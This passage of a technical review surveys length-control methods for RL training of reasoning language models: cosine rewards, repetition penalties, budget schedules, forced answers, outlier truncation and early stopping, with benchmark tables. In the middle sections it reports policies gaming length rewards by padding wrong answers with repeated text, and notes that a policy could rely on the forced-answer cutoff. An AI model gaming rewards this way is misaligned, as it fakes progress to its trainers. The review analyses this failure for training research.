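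0.5 − (L − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

to the reward, where "shortest" and "longest" are the extreme lengths in the group. The shortest response gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5.

This rule has no target length, so it keeps favoring shorter responses however short they already are. Responses of 1,000, 1,005 and 1,010 tokens get bonuses of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the same as responses of 1,000, 5,500 and 10,000 tokens. Adding the bonus to every response can also let a wrong answer score as high as a right one. With a correctness reward of 1 or 0, a wrong answer that is the shortest response earns 0.5, the same total as a right answer that is the longest.

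*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proposes GR³, which avoids that tie by multiplying the quality reward by a factor that depends on the response's length and the group's average length. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however short it is. The scale matters again with reward models that give negative scores, because shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise it.

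*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) adapts length control to open-ended tasks and limits how much a response can gain from being short. Its length coefficient grows in proportion to a response's relative shortening until that reaches 0.5, then stays constant. The paper compares this with NVIDIA's GRLC, which scores the lengths of the reasoning and the final answer separately, so a trainer can shorten the reasoning without also shortening the answer.

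Wu and colleagues compare accuracy and length on AIME 2024. They list O1-Pruner, DAST, LC-R1 and Kimi k1.5 as methods that compare lengths within a group.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Tokens | Accuracy, 7B model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0% | 15,498 | 55.1% | 13,088 |
| O1-Pruner | 28.9% | 10,361 | 49.2% | 9,719 |
| DAST | 26.9% | 7,745 | 45.6% | 7,578 |
| LC-R1 | 22.9% | 8,000 | 48.5% | 7,580 |

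O1-Pruner, DAST and LC-R1 all saved a third or more of the tokens on the smaller model, but they lost accuracy at both sizes. Wu and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, copied the O1-Pruner and DAST scores from other papers because those models were not available to test. They ran LC-R1 themselves and found that it lost about 7 points at each size. They argue that the pressure to shorten responses often pulls the policy away from changes that would improve accuracy.

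### Longer when wrong, shorter when right

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted long reasoning but had trouble keeping it within the context window. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with PPO, a window of 16,000 tokens and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Responses grew until they hit the limit, and training accuracy fell, at times to almost zero. The share of responses over the limit stopped rising before it reached 100 percent, so losing the reward did put some pressure on length, but too late to prevent the drop in accuracy.

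Their remedy, the cosine reward, depends on correctness and length together. Correct answers earn less as they get longer, which favours efficient solutions. Wrong answers lose less as they get longer, which encourages the policy to keep working when it is unlikely to be right. A response that reaches the limit receives a fixed penalty. For finished responses, half a cosine wave gives a smooth curve between the rewards r_0 at length zero and r_L at the limit:

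r(L) = r_L + ½ · (r_0 − r_L) · (1 + cos(πL / L_max))

For example, the reward for a correct answer might fall from 1 to 0.5 as the response gets longer, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −1 to −0.2. Reaching the limit of 16,000 tokens would incur a penalty of −1.

| Length | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.93 | −0.88 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.75 | −0.60 |
| 12,000 tokens | 0.57 | −0.32 |
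| 16,000 tokens (the limit) | −1 | −1 |

Giving an answer at 4,000 tokens has a positive expected reward only if the policy is right at least 49 percent of the time, but at 12,000 tokens the threshold falls to 36 percent. Yeo and colleagues describe this as trained risk aversion, and found that lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones made responses longer. When they let the reward for correct answers rise with length, response length increased sharply.

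With the cosine reward, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had steadier response lengths and training accuracy than with the plain reward, and it scored better on the researchers' tests. But the reward for longer wrong answers is easy to exploit. In the example, lengthening a wrong answer from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens raises its reward by 0.56, whatever the added text contains, and the reward for a wrong answer is highest just before the limit.

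Yeo and colleagues saw this happen after enough training. On hard questions, the model lengthened its reasoning by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they counted as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach.

*Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model trained with the cosine reward, also produced gradually longer text during training. Its developers interpreted this as more thorough reasoning. They may be right, but the reward would also have encouraged longer wrong answers without better reasoning, so the increase in length alone doesn't show that the reasoning became more thorough.

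### Penalising repeated text

To discourage repetition, Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeating n-grams (sequences of n tokens) within a response. They found that penalising the repeated tokens worked better than lowering the reward for the whole response. If a sound 2,000-token derivation ends in a 6,000-token loop, a penalty on the whole response also falls on the derivation, while a penalty on repeated tokens mostly spares it.

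The n-gram loop detector needs no reward model and can penalise a loop even if the response eventually stops, which a non-stop penalty can't do. But it can also flag useful checks as loops, as happened in *rStar2-Agent*. Using a longer n-gram avoids some of these false matches but misses loops that change a few words each time.

### Changing the budget during training

A short budget can shorten responses without any length term. *PAEC* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for 720 steps with a limit of 3,072 tokens per response. The truncation rate started at about a tenth, fell rapidly and stayed low. Average length also fell, then rose slightly in some runs.

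The model still learned under the limit. Ordinary GRPO raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 17.8 to 30.3 percent, with up to 8,192 tokens allowed during testing. The developers acknowledge that a larger budget might have helped responses with longer reasoning, but they didn't train a model with a larger budget for comparison.

Tests of a different model suggest that a short length limit can reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues had reported as losing no accuracy. It scored 50.6 percent on AIME 2024 and 33.6 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 55.1 and 39.9 percent for the model it started from. On two easier sets of problems, it scored slightly higher than the starting model. The short limit may have removed reasoning that only the hardest problems need.

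Many trainers start with a short budget and raise it in stages. In Wu and colleagues' tests, DeepScaleR-Preview, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 40.3 percent on AIME 2024, up from 30.0 percent for its starting model. Its average response was also shorter, at 9,430 tokens compared with 15,498. Raising the budget later therefore need not undo the earlier reduction in length.

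Khatri and colleagues measured how much computation a larger budget requires. They fitted a curve to each run's accuracy on held-out problems to estimate the final accuracy and the computation needed to reach half the total gain in accuracy. They measured computation in GPU-hours, each equal to one hour's work by one graphics processor.

| Generation budget | GPU-hours to half the gain | Estimated final accuracy |
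|---|---|---|
| 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 64.5% |

Training with the larger budget took more than four times as much computation to reach the halfway point, but its ceiling was 3.5 points higher. That difference is larger than the 2-point margin of error that Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs. Yeo and colleagues found a similar trade-off. With the same number of training examples, a model with an 8,000-token window did better than those with 4,000 or 16,000. They concluded that a model needs more training to use a longer window.

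A trainer also has to choose when to raise the limit. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) starts with 32,000 tokens and switches to 64,000 when the truncation rate exceeds 10 percent. Khatri and colleagues found that, with batches of 768 responses, a truncation rate of 10 to 15 percent usually came with a fall in performance that didn't reverse without intervention. They think truncation leaves too few usable responses in each batch, and a run with batches of 2,048 stayed stable at rates of up to about 7 percent. But the rising rate could also be a symptom of a policy that is already deteriorating.

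The weak point of an automatic rule is that the rate can rise above 10 percent for two different reasons. A policy with long but sound derivations needs a higher limit, but if the policy is stuck in loops, doubling the budget only makes the loops longer. *Loop the Loopies!* also tracks accuracy, average length and the randomness of the policy's choices, which can help distinguish the two cases.

### Forcing an answer

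Khatri and colleagues also gave overlong responses a chance to earn a reward. Their model writes its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. If the reasoning runs too long, the software inserts "Okay, time is up. Let me stop thinking and formulate a final answer" and closes the section. The model then has about 2,000 tokens to write its solution, which the checker can score like any other.

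The software interrupts the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens each time, so the model has to handle different amounts of reasoning. Truncation stayed below 5 percent for more than 90 percent of training with an 8-billion-parameter model. It stayed below 2 percent with a much larger model, and Khatri and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger model's better response to the interruption.

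In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, replacing interruptions with the gradual penalty on correct answers didn't improve performance. The two methods' estimated final accuracies were within the 2-point margin of error, so a trainer could reasonably choose either.

If the software interrupts the reasoning at a cutoff, a low truncation rate doesn't show that the policy has learned to finish by itself. An interrupted response with the right answer earns the full reward, so the reward does little to discourage long reasoning. The policy could reach the cutoff on every problem without raising the truncation rate, and its responses could be much longer when the model is later run without interruptions. Tracking the share of interrupted responses during training would show how often the policy relies on the cutoff.

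The policy didn't choose the tokens in the sentence that the software inserts, so the trainer should leave them out of the update, as with tool results. Otherwise, the policy may learn to write the sentence itself at unsuitable moments.

### Cutting only the outliers

Wu and colleagues noticed that responses also grew on problems the model had already mastered. When every response in a GRPO group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so those prompts can't have caused the growth. The researchers think that habits learned on hard problems, such as writing "wait" and starting another check, carry over to easy ones.

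Their method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, cuts long responses only in groups where every answer is correct. The cutoff is

T = mean length + 3 × standard deviation of length

rounded down to a whole token, and it applies only if it would remove at least 32 tokens. Suppose 31 responses have 1,000 tokens and one has 5,000. The mean is 1,125 and the standard deviation about 696, so the software cuts the long response at 3,212 tokens and checks the answer again. If the answer came later, the reward falls from 1 to 0. The cut response then has an advantage of about −5.6, and each of the others about 0.18.

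This creates a training signal from a group that would otherwise provide none, without penalising long reasoning on problems the policy sometimes gets wrong. The group has to be large, because in a group of eight no response can be more than about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, and a cutoff at three would never apply. Wu and colleagues used groups of 32, in which the rule affected only about 0.5 percent of responses.

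Training covered models of three sizes, with ordinary generation limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens in addition to the outlier rule. The table gives accuracy and average length on AIME 2024, with a test limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Model size | Starting model | Limit of 4,000 | Limit of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 43.1%, 3,342 tokens | 52.2%, 5,151 tokens |
| 7B | 55.1%, 13,088 tokens | 54.8%, 2,958 tokens | 62.6%, 4,903 tokens |
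| 32B | 72.4%, 10,299 tokens | 65.3%, 2,622 tokens | 73.2%, 4,151 tokens |

The 32-billion-parameter model lost 7 points with the 4,000-token limit but none with 8,000. Since both runs used the outlier rule, the shorter general limit probably removed useful reasoning. The higher scores of the smaller models also reflect the reinforcement learning itself. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same dataset with DAPO reached 57.6 percent at 9,983 tokens, which is a fairer baseline for the 62.6 percent than the starting model's score.

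Although the outlier rule changed so few responses, it quickly made the policy's choices less varied, especially at words such as "wait" and "however" that often begin another line of reasoning. Wu and colleagues added a targeted KL penalty to slow this loss of variety. They also changed how they sampled prompts, because groups with only correct answers, and therefore the cut responses, would otherwise have dominated the later updates. The results come from the outlier rule combined with both of these changes.

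### Stopping during generation

Dynamic Outlier Truncation saves no generation time on the responses it cuts, because it needs the whole group's lengths first. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, instead try to stop failing responses while the model is still writing. Their method, Early-Stopping PPO, compares each sampled token with the one the policy considered most likely:

g_t = log p(most likely token) − log p(sampled token)

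If the policy samples its favourite, g is 0. If it samples a token with a probability of 10 percent when another had 60 percent, g is log 6, or about 1.8. The software rescales these values using averages from earlier batches and combines them into a running average z, in which recent tokens count more. It ends the response when

z_t > β · max(V_t, ε)

where V_t is the critic's prediction, β controls how tolerant the rule is, and ε is a minimum. A response therefore stops sooner if the policy has recently made many unlikely choices and the critic expects a low reward. The trainer gives it a failure reward at that token.

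Ending a response soon after a mistake also helps PPO penalise the right tokens, because a penalty at the end mostly affects the last few dozen tokens until the critic learns to recognise the mistake.

Li and colleagues trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models for 500 steps. The table shows the larger model's accuracy on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC, and on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The last column gives the average response length during training.

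| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 45.25% | 82.94% | 85.43% | 4,189 |
| DAPO | 45.57% | 83.76% | 85.95% | 4,043 |
| Early-Stopping PPO | 46.28% | 85.83% | 87.42% | 3,278 |

The 22 percent saving compared with PPO is clearer than the 1-point gain on AIME. The small model's AIME score was slightly below DAPO's. When Li and colleagues stopped responses at random, about as often as their rule did, accuracy on AIME was only 42.4 percent. This suggests that the rule finds better places to stop than chance.

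The rule can still end good reasoning, because an unlikely token may be a mistake or the start of an unusual solution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it will stop some responses that could have recovered. They switch it on only after the critic has had time to learn, and they can adjust β to keep the share of stopped responses near a target. If the target stays the same while the policy improves, that adjustment could make the rule stop more good responses.

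The rule also works poorly on loops. A model that repeats a sentence often gives each next token a probability close to 1, so g stays close to zero and the running average stays below the threshold. The response then continues to the token limit, where a non-stop penalty could still apply.

Tool-using agents gather information through their actions, so a lack of new information is another sign of failure. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) stop a run when several turns in a row barely narrow down the possible solutions. In a number-guessing game, for example, repeating a question rules out no new candidates. Across five tasks, stopping such runs raised scores by up to 30 points and cut token use by up to 34 percent.

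They also prove that a long, useless ending can give good early questions a negative advantage. Cutting it off reduces that distortion, but waiting too few turns risks ending a run that was about to make progress. Under their assumptions, the risk of wrongly stopping a useful run stays below δ if the number of turns k satisfies

k · m² ≥ 2σ² · log(1/δ)

where σ is the noise in the measure of progress and m is the margin between useful progress and the stopping threshold, after allowing for bias in the measure. If m equals σ, six turns keep the risk below 5 percent, but if m is half of σ, it takes 24. The proof assumes that every useful turn makes at least some minimum progress. Real research often includes several unhelpful searches before a good one, and many tasks don't have a list of possible solutions to count.
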